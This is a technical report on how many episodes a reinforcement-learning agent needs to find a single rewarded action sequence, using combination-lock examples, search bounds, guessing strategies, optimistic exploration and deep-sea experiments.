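# Sparse terminal rewards as a search problem: how many episodes it takes to find one rewarded action sequence, and how shaping the reward changes this

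## The problem: one rewarded sequence and no signal before the end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment it does not know in advance and receives numbers, called rewards, that depend on what it does. Its task is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists uses that range from arcade video games to circuit design and the steering of stratospheric balloons.

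The method depends on the agent receiving some reward to learn from. In many tasks, the reward comes only at the end, and only if a long sequence of actions was right. An agent that starts with no knowledge of such a task must first find a working sequence by chance, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. In simple cases, we can therefore calculate how many attempts the agent should expect to need and how much a change to the task or the reward reduces that number.

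### Basic terms

A warehouse robot has to drive from a loading bay to a charging dock. A *state* is the agent's current situation, here the robot's position on the floor. An *action* is a move the agent can make: one square forward, back, left or right. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and may give a reward. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start state to the end. The robot's episode ends when it reaches the dock or has made 50 moves. The *horizon*, H, is the number of actions in an episode.

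The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action. Policies are usually partly random. For example, at a certain crossing the robot might turn left with probability 0.7 and go straight with probability 0.3. Learning means changing these probabilities.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from some moment to the end of the episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

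return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from an action taken in that state, under a given policy. For example, if reaching the dock gives a reward of 1, γ is 1, and the robot's current policy gets it from a certain aisle to the dock in three episodes out of ten, that aisle has a value of 0.3.

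Rewards differ in when they arrive and in how often they differ from zero. A *terminal reward* comes only at the end of an episode, while a per-step reward can follow any action. A *sparse* reward is zero on almost all episodes or steps, while a *dense* reward gives some information on most of them. A terminal reward need not be sparse across episodes. A chess program that plays opponents of its own strength learns the result only when the game is over, but over a thousand games it has many wins and losses to compare. A per-step reward can also be very sparse. For example, a robot that earns a point whenever it picks up a coin will earn almost nothing in a large building with only one coin.

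A terminal reward is hard to learn from when it is zero on nearly every episode. In an early analysis of search in reinforcement learning, Whitehead (1991) used a similar reward of 1 for entering a goal state and 0 otherwise. *Go-Explore* (2019) presents an algorithm for problems with such rewards, which it describes as requiring precise sequences of many actions. One of its two test cases is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

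### The 20-step lock

In this literature, a *combination lock* is a task with only one right action at each step and a reward only if every action is right. The running example is a lock with a horizon of 20 and two actions, left and right, at every step. One sequence of 20 actions, the same in every episode, earns a reward of 1. All other sequences earn 0, including the 20 with only one wrong action.

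With A actions available at each of H steps there are N = A^H possible sequences. For the 20-step lock,

N = 2^20 = 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step earns the reward in any one episode with probability (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. This is the *success probability*, p, of its policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses no discounting for tasks with a fixed horizon. Under this convention, p is also the value of the start state.

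Each further step doubles the number of possible sequences. With two actions per step, a 20-step lock has 1,048,576 sequences and a 30-step lock has 1,073,741,824. Adding a third action at each step of the 20-step lock has an even larger effect, raising the count to 3^20, or 3,486,784,401.

The lock comes in two versions. In the *blind lock*, the agent knows only which actions it has taken until it receives a reward of 0 or 1 after the twentieth. In the *visible lock*, the agent sees at once when an action was wrong. This version is like a corridor with two doors at every stage, one leading onward and the other into a closed room where the agent can no longer earn the reward in that episode. Foster and Rakhlin's combination lock has this form. A good action moves the agent to the next state in a chain, a bad action moves it to a dead end, and the only reward is at the end of the chain.

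Both versions give a reward of 1 for one sequence and 0 for the other 1,048,575. They differ only in what the agent observes during an episode. The difficulty of a task can therefore depend on the agent's observations as well as the reward, though people often speak of a "sparse-reward problem" as if the reward alone determined it.

The blind lock amounts to a single choice among 1,048,576 options, because the agent receives no feedback between its first action and its last. A problem with one choice followed by one reward is called a *bandit*, after the slot machine. Foster and Rakhlin point out that any episodic task can be viewed as a bandit whose options are complete policies. On their account, reinforcement learning differs from a bandit problem because the agent also observes the states and rewards along the way.

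The combination lock and the idea behind it are both decades old. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) compares an evolutionary search for the one useful wiring of a neural network to looking for a needle in a haystack. Combination locks have been hard cases in reinforcement learning theory since the early 1990s. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses one and traces the construction back at least to *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993).

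### Finding the reward, explaining it and repeating it

To open the lock every time, an agent must solve three problems that discussions of sparse reward often treat as one. It must find the reward for the first time (*exploration*), work out which of its actions earned the reward (*credit assignment*), and change its policy so that it earns the reward reliably.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names generalization, exploration and credit assignment as the classical problems an agent must solve together. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduces a set of test tasks, gives nearly the same list but replaces credit assignment with "long-term consequences". Generalization means using past experience to act well in new situations. It matters little in the lock, because every episode begins in the same state and has the same solution. The agent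 must still learn to repeat a success reliably, since a policy that has succeeded once by luck may be very unlikely to succeed again.

Before the first success in the lock, exploration is plain search. Every sequence the agent has tried has earned 0, so it doesn't face the trade-off that textbooks usually present, in which an agent gives up a choice it knows to be good to try one that might be better. Whitehead described learning as a process in which the agent "searches the world for states that yield reward", and he analysed the time to the first solution separately. He gave the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. Most of what it does will be useless or will take it further from a working engine.

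Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome from experience, and they trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They illustrate it with a small task in which the agent makes several choices but only the first determines whether it gets the reward. If this task is extended to 20 two-way choices, an agent that chooses by coin toss succeeds in half of its episodes, so unlike with the lock, it needs little exploration to find the reward. But the agent can't tell from a single success that only the first of its 20 actions affected the reward.

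The agent can only work out which choices mattered by comparing episodes. Suppose it knows that exactly one of the 20 choices decides the outcome, but not which one. After ten random episodes, each of the 19 irrelevant choices has a 2 in 1,024 chance of having either always matched the results or always opposed them. The probability that any of them still fits the results is therefore at most 38 in 1,024, or just under 4%. About ten episodes are enough, provided the agent keeps track of what it did in each.

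In the lock, almost all the difficulty lies in finding the first success. All 20 actions are necessary, so an agent that knows it is facing a lock has no credit left to assign after that success. An agent that does not know this may still have to work out which actions mattered, since it cannot tell from one success whether all of them did. In the blind lock, a better method of credit assignment does not make the first success come sooner, because every return before it is the same.

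If the lock never changes, an agent with a memory could record the winning sequence and replay it. Standard learning algorithms generally shift the policy's probabilities a little after each batch of experience instead, because many environments involve chance. In those environments, replaying past actions will not always work, and an algorithm that committed fully to every lucky episode would often commit to a mistake.

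A policy can be nearly right at every step and still fail most of the time. If the agent picks the right action with probability q at each of the 20 steps, its success probability is q^20. With q = 0.9 it opens the lock in about 12% of episodes, and with q = 0.99 in about 82%. To succeed half the time, it needs q to be about 0.966. Going from the first success to reliable success can therefore take a lot of further training, but this differs in kind from the original search because the agent now has successes to learn from.

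The rest of this report is mainly about exploration, meaning how long it takes to earn the reward for the first time and what shortens that time. It discusses credit assignment and repeating the rewarded sequence reliably where they affect exploration, or where a remedy for one of these problems makes another worse.

### What the agent can learn from failure

An agent that chooses each action by coin toss succeeds in about one in a million episodes of the 20-step lock. The length of the search therefore depends on what the agent can learn from failed episodes.

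If the first episode ends with a reward of 0, the agent in the blind lock learns only that one sequence is wrong, which leaves 1,048,575 others. In the visible lock it learns more. For example, if its first action turns out to be wrong, it can rule out all 524,288 sequences that begin with that action.

If the agent can see the lock's states, the point at which it leaves the chain shows which of its actions were right up to then. Foster and Rakhlin write that choosing actions uniformly at random "brings no information about the optimal sequence of actions" unless all of the choices happen to be good, which, taken literally, is too strong for such a lock. But their conclusion holds for an agent that keeps choosing at random, because it ignores this information. A method that does not adapt its exploration to what it has observed needs on the order of 2^H episodes, even when using those observations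 would have avoided most of them.

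## The expected number of episodes when failures reveal nothing

In the blind lock, each failure rules out only one sequence, so the length of the search is a matter of counting.

### Guessing with repeats

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every step and keeps no record of what it has tried. Each episode then succeeds with probability p = 1/N, whatever happened earlier. Let E be the expected number of episodes up to and including the first success. The agent always plays one episode, and with probability 1 − p it fails and faces the same problem again. Therefore

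E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = N.

For the 20-step lock this is 1,048,576 episodes. The number of episodes follows a geometric distribution, which is widely spread around its average. The probability that the agent has not succeeded after n episodes is (1 − 1/N)^n, or roughly e^(−n/N). Half of all searches end within about 727,000 episodes, but 37% are still running after 1,048,576, and 99% have ended only after about 4.8 million. Because past failures don't change the chance of success, an agent that has failed two million times still needs, on average, another 1,048,576 episodes.

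The formula E = 1/p holds for any task and any policy, as long as the policy stays the same and the episodes are independent. Most of the variations below only change p.

### Guessing without repeats

An agent that goes through the sequences in random order, without trying any of them twice, is equally likely to find the right one at each of the N places in its order. The average is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2,

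or 524,288.5 episodes for the 20-step lock. Avoiding repeats halves the average and also removes the very long searches. The agent is certain to finish within 1,048,576 episodes, and 99% of searches end within 1.04 million.

Early in the search, however, avoiding repeats makes hardly any difference. After 10,000 episodes, an agent that avoids repeats has a 0.954% chance of having succeeded, compared with 0.949% for one that doesn't, because a random guesser rarely repeats a sequence when there are about a million to choose from. In a 60-step lock, with about 10^18 sequences, no agent could try more than a tiny share of them, so a record of past failures would be practically useless.

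### Why no method does better

If the key is 20 lefts, a method that always tries 20 lefts first opens the lock in one episode. The claim that (N + 1)/2 is optimal therefore has to be about averages or worst cases. For every method, there is at least one key that takes an average of (N + 1)/2 or more episodes to find.

The first case is a method that makes no random choices. It receives only zeros until its first success, so its guesses up to then follow a list fixed in advance. If the key is drawn uniformly at random, then after m different failures the remaining N − m sequences are all equally likely to be the key, and no untried sequence is a better next guess than another. If the list contains no repeats, the key is equally likely to be at each of its N places, so the average number of episodes to the first success is (N + 1)/2. Repeats cannot lower this average, because they only delay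 the sequences not yet tried.

A randomised method could make all its random choices before the first episode and then follow one fixed list, so it is a random mixture of such lists. Each list needs at least (N + 1)/2 episodes on average over the keys, so the mixture does too. The average over keys cannot exceed the expected number for the worst key, so the worst key also takes at least (N + 1)/2 episodes in expectation. This step from deterministic methods on a random problem to randomised methods on their worst problem applies Yao's minimax principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977.

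The proof places no limit on the agent's computing power or memory, so the same bound applies to a large neural network and a simple counter, provided that neither has prior information about the key.

### The needle in a haystack

In the theory of optimisation, the blind lock is known as the needle-in-a-haystack problem. A hidden string of n bits has the value 1, all other strings have the value 0, and an algorithm can only ask for the value of one string at a time. Droste, Jansen and colleagues (2001), in *A New Framework for the Valuation of Algorithms for Black-Box Optimization*, measured the difficulty of such problems by the expected number of queries that the best possible algorithm needs on its worst instance. For the needle they found 2^(n−1) + 1/2, which is 524,288.5 for n = 20. They also showed that no class of functions on n-bit strings can exceed this number, so a search over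 bit strings can't be harder than the blind lock. (The same paper covers functions with graded values and misleading ones, which later sections take up.)

Random search and a simple evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, both achieve the lowest possible expected number of episodes if they never try the same string twice. The (1+1) EA keeps one string, makes a copy in which it flips each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the original if the copy is at least as good. Droste and colleagues remark that such an algorithm can be optimal on needle problems and still be slow, although people sometimes call evolutionary algorithms bad at these problems.

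Without the rule against repeats, the (1+1) EA produces an exact copy with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 1/e, and wastes that query. Its expected cost is then about 2^n/(1 − 1/e), or 1.58 × 2^n. (The paper prints the factor as 3.16, which does not match the formula beside it.)

Droste and colleagues put the average storage needed to avoid repeats by listing everything tried at 2^(n−1) − 1/2 strings, which is more than half a million for the 20-step lock. In the blind lock, the agent can avoid repeats by remembering only its last guess. It picks a random starting sequence, reads it as a binary number and adds one after every failure, returning to zero after the largest number. The expected number of episodes is still 524,288.5.

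*Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) extended the result to any finite set of candidates, which covers locks with more than two actions per step. It also showed how an easy problem can become a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Finding the shortest routes from one town to all others is easy with a map. But suppose an algorithm has no map and can only propose a complete set of routes and learn its total length. If all roads outside one particular set have infinite length, every proposal except one has the same infinite total length, so the algorithm can only guess.

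### Several keys and irrelevant actions

Many tasks have more than one solution. If K of the N sequences earn the reward, a random guess succeeds with probability K/N. The expected number of episodes is N/K when guesses can repeat and (N + 1)/(K + 1) when they can't. The second formula comes from trying the sequences in random order. The K rewarded sequences divide the other N − K into K + 1 stretches with an average length of (N − K)/(K + 1), and the search ends one episode after the first stretch.

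For example, suppose the 20-step lock also opens when one action is wrong. It then has 21 rewarded sequences, and the expected number of episodes falls to about 49,900 with repeated guesses and 47,700 without. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (Doerr and Kelley, 2024) derives the exact expected number for a search that changes one randomly chosen bit after each failure. Its formula gives about 62,800 episodes for the modified lock and 1.11 million for the original. This search needs more episodes than independent guessing, partly because it sometimes undoes its last change and repeats a sequence that has already failed.

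If only m of the H actions affect the reward, a random guess succeeds with probability A^(−m), so the expected number of episodes is A^m, regardless of H. If ten steps of a 20-step lock matter and each step has two possible actions, the expected number is 1,024, whether or not the agent knows which ten matter.

If the agent knows which ten actions are relevant, it can avoid repeating any combination of them, which lowers the expected number of episodes to 512.5. Avoiding repeats of complete sequences barely helps, because 1,024 different sequences share the same ten relevant actions. The formula for K rewarded sequences still gives 1,023 episodes. Droste and colleagues proved in 2003 that when the positions of the relevant actions are unknown, the best method needs between 512.5 and 1,024 episodes in its worst case.

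The length of the blind stretch can also largely determine how many episodes the search takes when the rest of the task is easy. In *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, Lehre and Witt (2010) studied a problem in which an algorithm gets credit for each correct bit except the last m, which count only when the whole string is right. They showed that any algorithm that makes each new guess by randomly changing one earlier guess, without favouring any position or bit value, needs at least 2^(m−2) queries, however quickly it solves the other bits.

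### A policy that is partly right

An agent rarely has to start by choosing actions uniformly at random. If it has probability q of choosing the right action at each of H steps, an episode succeeds with probability q^H, so the agent needs q^(−H) episodes on average to succeed once. The table gives this average for three values of q.

| Chance of the right action at each step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
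|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 194 | 37,600 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Small gains in accuracy greatly reduce the expected number of episodes. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 in the 20-step lock reduces it from about a million to 27,400. To find the reward within 1,000 episodes on average, an agent needs a per-step accuracy of 0.71 for 20 steps, 0.93 for 100 steps and 0.993 for 1,000 steps. The expected number still grows exponentially with the horizon for any fixed q below 1, but at q = 0.99 it grows so slowly that a 100-step task takes only about 2.7 episodes on average.

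These gains depend on the policy favoring the right actions. Suppose it picks the right action with probability 0.6 at ten of the steps and 0.4 at the other ten. Its average accuracy is still 0.5, but its success probability is 0.24^10, and the expected number of episodes rises to about 1.58 million. A policy with arbitrary preferences therefore tends to do worse than one that chooses by flipping a fair coin.

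### Parallel workers

Running 1,000 copies of the agent at once makes the search faster but does not reduce the number of episodes it uses. If the copies divide the sequences between them, they find the key of the 20-step lock after about 525 rounds, or about 524,800 episodes in total. *Why Botnets Work* (Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for password guessing by networks of hijacked computers: coordination reduces the work of each machine, while the total number of guesses stays the same.

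Without coordination, the workers repeat each other's guesses. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, showed that if all candidates are equally likely, the best each worker can do is choose at random among those it has not yet tried itself. For a large number of workers, this takes about twice as long as a coordinated search. In the example it takes 1,048 rounds, hardly better than the 1,049 that workers with no memory would need. The uncoordinated search is more robust, though, because if a worker in the coordinated search crashes, its share of the sequences may go unsearched.

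The worst arrangement is for all the workers to go through the same list in the same order. They then use 1,000 times as many episodes as a single worker and save no time.

### When some keys are more likely than others

Now suppose the agent knows the probability p_i of each possible key i. An agent with a memory minimizes the average number of episodes by trying the keys in order of decreasing probability, because swapping a less likely key with a more likely one that comes after it always lowers the average. Cryptographers call this minimum *guesswork*, as in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024).

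For an agent without a memory, the best rule is less obvious. It has to draw each guess from some fixed distribution, in which key i has probability s_i. If i is the right key, the agent needs 1/s_i episodes on average, so its overall expected cost is

p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + … + p_N/s_N.

The best s_i minimise this sum while adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a very small amount of probability from one key to another must leave the sum unchanged. Raising s_i lowers the sum at a rate of p_i/s_i², so this rate must be the same for all keys. Therefore s_i must be proportional to √p_i, and substituting this into the sum gives a minimum of (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)².

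*Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits this result to Sundaresan. Press derived it in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* for airport security checks, where screeners cannot keep track of whom they have already searched.

Guessing each key with probability equal to its chance of being right is no better than guessing uniformly. With s_i = p_i, every term in the sum equals 1, so the expected number of guesses is still N. Press explains that such a searcher spends too much effort rechecking the same likely candidates.

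In the 20-step lock, suppose the agent knows that the right action at each step is left with probability 0.8, independently of the other steps. If it goes left 80% of the time, it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average. Salamatian and colleagues point out that when the steps are independent, the agent can apply the square-root rule to each one separately. Here √0.8 is twice √0.2, so the agent should go left two thirds of the time. Each step then multiplies the expected number of episodes by 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 instead of 2, which gives 1.8^20, or about 127,500. An agent with a memory, which starts with 20 lefts and then tries the sequences with one right, two rights and so on, needs about 21,800.

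A general bound by Arikan, which Salamatian and colleagues quote, implies that memory can reduce the expected number of episodes under the square-root rule by at most a factor of 1 + ln N, which is about 15 for the 20-step lock. Memory helps even less if the right sequence does not always earn its reward. Suppose the lock jams half of the time, so that a failed key may have been the right one. If all keys are equally likely, an agent without memory needs 2N episodes on average. An agent with memory has to go through its list repeatedly and needs about 1.5N, so memory saves a quarter of the episodes instead of half.

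The square-root rule minimises the average number of guesses, which depends heavily on the unlikely keys. An agent that can make only a few guesses should favour the likely keys more strongly. Salamatian and colleagues compared the two distributions on the 10,000 most common passwords in a sample leaked from Adobe. Guessing each password in proportion to how often people used it worked well for a small number of attempts but took 10,000 guesses on average, while the square-root rule took about 6,600.

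### How much an agent learns per episode

Information theory gives another way to see the difficulty. The key of a lock with A actions at each of H steps contains H log₂ A bits, which is 20 bits for the running example. If an episode succeeds with probability p, the agent learns at most

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average from finding out whether it earned the reward. This quantity, the *binary entropy*, is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals one bit. It is 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01.

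A yes-or-no reward therefore gives at most one bit per episode. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article on adapting language models with fewer resources, uses this to estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes. The true amount would be lower wherever the model nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded.

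For the first guess at the 20-step lock, h(p) is about 0.00002 bits. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of success, which would give the agent all 20 bits but has a probability of about one in a million. A first failure yields only 0.0000014 bits. After 524,288 different failures, the agent has ruled out half of the sequences and gained one bit in total.

The information gained per episode rises as the candidates run out, but the total is fixed. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the more general result that the information an agent gains about an unknown quantity over all episodes cannot exceed its initial uncertainty about it. In the blind lock, an agent that avoids repeats gains 20 bits over an average of 524,288.5 episodes, or about 0.00004 bits per episode.

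Yes-or-no answers can be much more informative than this. If the agent could ask about each action separately, such as whether the first is left, every answer would give it one full bit and it would know the key after 20 questions. Droste and colleagues proved in 2003 that with k possible answers per query, a search among N candidates takes at least log_k N − 1 queries, rounded up, which is 19 for the lock. The blind lock takes an expected 524,288.5 episodes because the agent can only ask about one complete sequence at a time.

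## What changes when the agent can see its progress

The reward is as sparse in the visible lock as in the blind lock, but a systematic agent finds the visible lock's rewarded sequence in about 11 episodes. Because it sees at once when an action was wrong, it can solve the lock one step at a time.

### Eleven episodes instead of half a million

The agent records the correct actions it has found. In each episode, it replays them in order and then tries a new action at the first unsolved step. If that action is correct, the agent continues to the next step in the same episode. If it is wrong, the agent enters the closed room and can learn nothing more about the lock until the next episode.

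A wrong action therefore costs one episode, and a right action costs nothing. If every key is equally likely, the right action is equally likely to be at any place in the order in which the agent tries the A actions. The number of wrong tries at a step is then 0, 1, … or A − 1 with equal probability, which averages (A − 1)/2. Adding this up over H steps, plus the final episode in which every action is right, gives

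average = 1 + H(A − 1)/2, maximum = 1 + H(A − 1).

For the 20-step lock, the search takes 11 episodes on average and 21 at most, and about 96% of searches take between 7 and 15. No method has a lower average, because each episode can reveal at most one wrong action on the chain, and all untried actions at an unsolved step are equally likely to be right.

When the agent can see its progress, making the lock ten steps longer adds five episodes to the average number needed to open it, whereas without that feedback it multiplies the average by about 1,024. Adding a third action at each step raises the average with visible progress from 11 episodes to 21.

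The agent also receives more information. While it is on the chain, it learns from each action which of the two options is right at that step, which is one bit. An agent that guesses at random leaves the chain after about two actions, so its first episode yields about 2 bits, compared with 0.00002 in the blind lock. The one-bit limit does not apply here because nearly all of this information comes from the states the agent observes.

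The calculation assumes that a right action always works. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a harder test called the Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock, in which even the right action sometimes sends the agent to the dead end, so one failure doesn't prove that an action was wrong. If right actions failed 10% of the time, three failures in a row would be strong evidence against an action, but an agent replaying 19 known steps would reach the twentieth in only 14% of episodes. The test also has two locks, with rewards of 0.25 and 1, so an agent that has opened the lock with the smaller reward may stop looking for the other.

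### Optimistic values and a cost for every action

Unlike the systematic agent, a general learning algorithm isn't designed specifically for a lock, so it needs some other mechanism that favours untried actions. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores a value for every action in every state. After each action, it moves that action's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

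If all values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, every update before the first success leaves the values at zero. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, points out that such an agent "does not even remember which actions it has already executed". If it breaks ties at random, it wanders at random, and reaching the goal can take a number of actions exponential in the number of states.

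Whitehead had made this observation in 1991. Sebastian Thrun then showed in 1992 that Q-learning needs only polynomially many actions if it also counts how often it has tried each action. In 1993, Koenig and Simmons proved that the extra counters are unnecessary. Either of two small changes is enough:

- Every action costs 1, and all values start at zero.
- Only the goal gives a reward, as before, but all values start at 1.

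In their setting, the agent keeps acting until it reaches the goal, so there are no episodes. The 20-step lock fits this setting if a wrong action sends the agent back to the first step. Suppose every action gives a reward of −1 and the agent first goes left, which is wrong. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, the value of left falls to −1 while the value of right stays at 0, so the agent goes right next. If the agent were instead rewarded only at the goal, with values starting at 0, both actions would still have a value of 0 and the agent would have to choose at random again.

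The two changes work for the same reason. With a discounted goal reward of 1, a value of γ^k means that the goal is k + 1 actions away. With a cost of 1 per action and no discounting, a value of −(k + 1) means the same. Koenig uses this correspondence to show that the agent chooses the same actions in both versions until it reaches the goal, if it starts from corresponding values and breaks ties in the same way. In both, the agent's initial values imply that the goal may be very close, and the agent corrects these values as it acts.

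For a deterministic environment with n states, Koenig gives a tight worst-case bound on the order of n³ actions for Q-learning. An online form of value iteration, which also uses knowledge of where each action leads, needs on the order of n². The version of the lock that sends the agent back has 21 states including the goal, so n³ is 9,261 and n² is 441, ignoring constant factors. An agent that chooses each action by coin toss needs 2,097,150 actions on average.

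Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that an agent can shorten the search further by learning a model of its actions or using prior knowledge of how the states connect.

The bounds for ordinary Q-learning do not cover environments with random outcomes, where a few unlucky results can push the estimated value of a good action below that of its alternatives. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate may then never try the good action again or correct the mistake. Koenig credits Leslie Kaelbling with naming this problem "sticking".

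### Bonuses for rarely tried actions

A more general approach is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, in which the agent assumes each action is as good as the evidence so far allows. Trying an action then either leads to something useful or teaches the agent to expect less from it. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, note that optimism solves the ordinary combination lock in a number of episodes polynomial in H.

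Algorithms often implement optimism by adding a bonus to the reward. A common choice is c/√m, where m is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and c is a constant. An action tried 100 times then gets a tenth of the bonus of an action tried once. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how bonuses attract the agent to uncertain actions and shrink as trying those actions reduces the uncertainty. Unlike a single optimistic starting value, a bonus can stay large enough to keep the agent trying an action after a run of bad luck.

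The bonus has to count towards the value of earlier states. In the visible lock, the bonus for an untried action at step 15 helps only if it gives the agent a reason to choose the right actions at the first 14 steps. An agent that considers only the bonus for its next action has no reason to repeat a path it already knows.

Simple counts are of little use when the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how familiar an observation is from how much a prediction model's probability for it changes when the model is trained on it again (*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, 2026).

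Other rewards for novelty can distract the agent. If it gets rewards for surprise, a display of random pictures will keep producing rewards even after the agent has learned that the pictures are random. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows that an agent can prefer to keep such a display running although it learns nothing more about the world from it.

### The deep-sea experiments

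*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) tests exploration on a task closely related to the visible lock. A diver starts in the top left cell of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The diver opens it only by going right at all N steps, and these moves carry a total penalty of 0.01. The action that moves the diver right, out of the two available, varies from cell to cell, so the agent has to learn it for each one.

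The grid has only N² states, but an agent that chooses at random opens the chest once every 2^N episodes on average. For N = 50, that is about 1.1 × 10^15 episodes. An agent that knows the rules needs about N/2 episodes.

Several common ways of choosing actions fail here. An agent that maximises its expected reward never goes to the chest, because treasure and bomb cancel out on average and the trip carries a penalty. If random actions are added to this policy, the agent is expected to take on the order of 2^N episodes to learn. An agent that values only the information from its next action does no better. Once it knows which action means "right" in the first cell, it has no reason to accept the penalty for going that way again.

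An optimistic agent assumes that the chest contains treasure until it learns otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows how to, solves at least one new cell per episode and finishes within about N episodes. Osband and colleagues call this *deep exploration*, in which the agent takes several steps that bring neither reward nor information in order to reach a place where it can learn something.

The most optimistic estimate consistent with the data is hard to compute with a neural network, so Osband and colleagues use a random estimate instead. In the basic version of their algorithm, before each episode, the agent adds noise to the rewards it has recorded and fits a value function to the result, which it then follows for the whole episode. The noise averages out where the agent has a lot of data, but where it has little, the estimates vary widely, and occasionally one is high enough that the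 agent goes all the way to a distant state.

An agent that tosses a coin at every step almost never makes 50 right moves in a row. An agent that already knows the way to the chest can make all 50 after a single random draw that makes the chest look valuable. In the deep-sea task, an agent that draws a plausible belief before each episode expects treasure about half the time, so Osband and colleagues estimate that it needs up to 2N episodes, compared with N for the optimistic agent.

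They measured learning time as the first episode by which the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward had fallen below 0.5 per episode. The results depended on how the agent represented its values:

- **A separate value for every state and action.** The learning times were largely consistent with theoretical bounds, which suggest growth of about N⁵ for the randomised method and N⁷ for UCRL2, an established optimistic algorithm. This is polynomial, but much steeper than for an agent that knows the rules.
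- **Values built from a set of suitable features.** Learning time grew roughly as N². The agent also learned the task at N = 50.
- **Neural networks.** The agent used several networks trained on different random samples of its experience. At N = 25, the benefit of adding networks levelled off at about 20.

It matters that the meaning of the actions varies in this test, because if the same action always meant "right", a network with lucky starting weights could find the path without having learned anything.

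Another experiment used a task without a grid, in which the agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it. The agent earned a reward only while the pole was upright and steady near the centre, and it received a small penalty for applying force. DQN, a widely used form of Q-learning with neural networks, explored by occasionally taking random actions and learned to stay still. The randomised method learned to swing the pole up with the same network architecture, but failed with linear or single-layer value functions, so this task required both deep exploration and a suitable network.

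### Exploring without any reward

An agent that can see states can also explore before it has a reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. The agent first explores an environment with S states and A actions without receiving reward. It then gets a reward function and has to compute a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, using only the data it has already collected.

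For each state and step, the algorithm assigns an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state at that step and learns policies for doing so. It then collects data by running a random mixture of all these policies. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect the value of any policy.

As ε shrinks, the number of episodes grows as H⁵S²A/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the order of H²S²A/ε². When the agent knows the reward in advance, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough, so preparing for every possible reward adds a factor of S to the number of episodes.

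These bounds are polynomial, but they can still be large. Transitions in this setting may depend on the step, so the 20-step lock can be described with only two states, "all right so far" and "already wrong". Even with two states, H⁵S²A is 25.6 million, far more than the lock's million sequences. The guarantee covers highly random environments, and most of that data is unnecessary for a deterministic lock. For a 60-step lock, the same expression is about 6 billion, far less than the 10^18 possible sequences.

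### Long episodes with few states

Episode length may matter very little if the agent keeps returning to the same few states. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved the conjecture that the number of episodes must grow at least polynomially with the horizon H. It gave an algorithm for which that number grows only polynomially with log H.

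If the agent has often taken a certain action in a certain state, the algorithm can reuse the recorded outcomes to simulate another policy. It plays a real episode only when a simulation is likely to run out of records. This lets it evaluate a huge set of policies from relatively few episodes, although the computation may be enormous.

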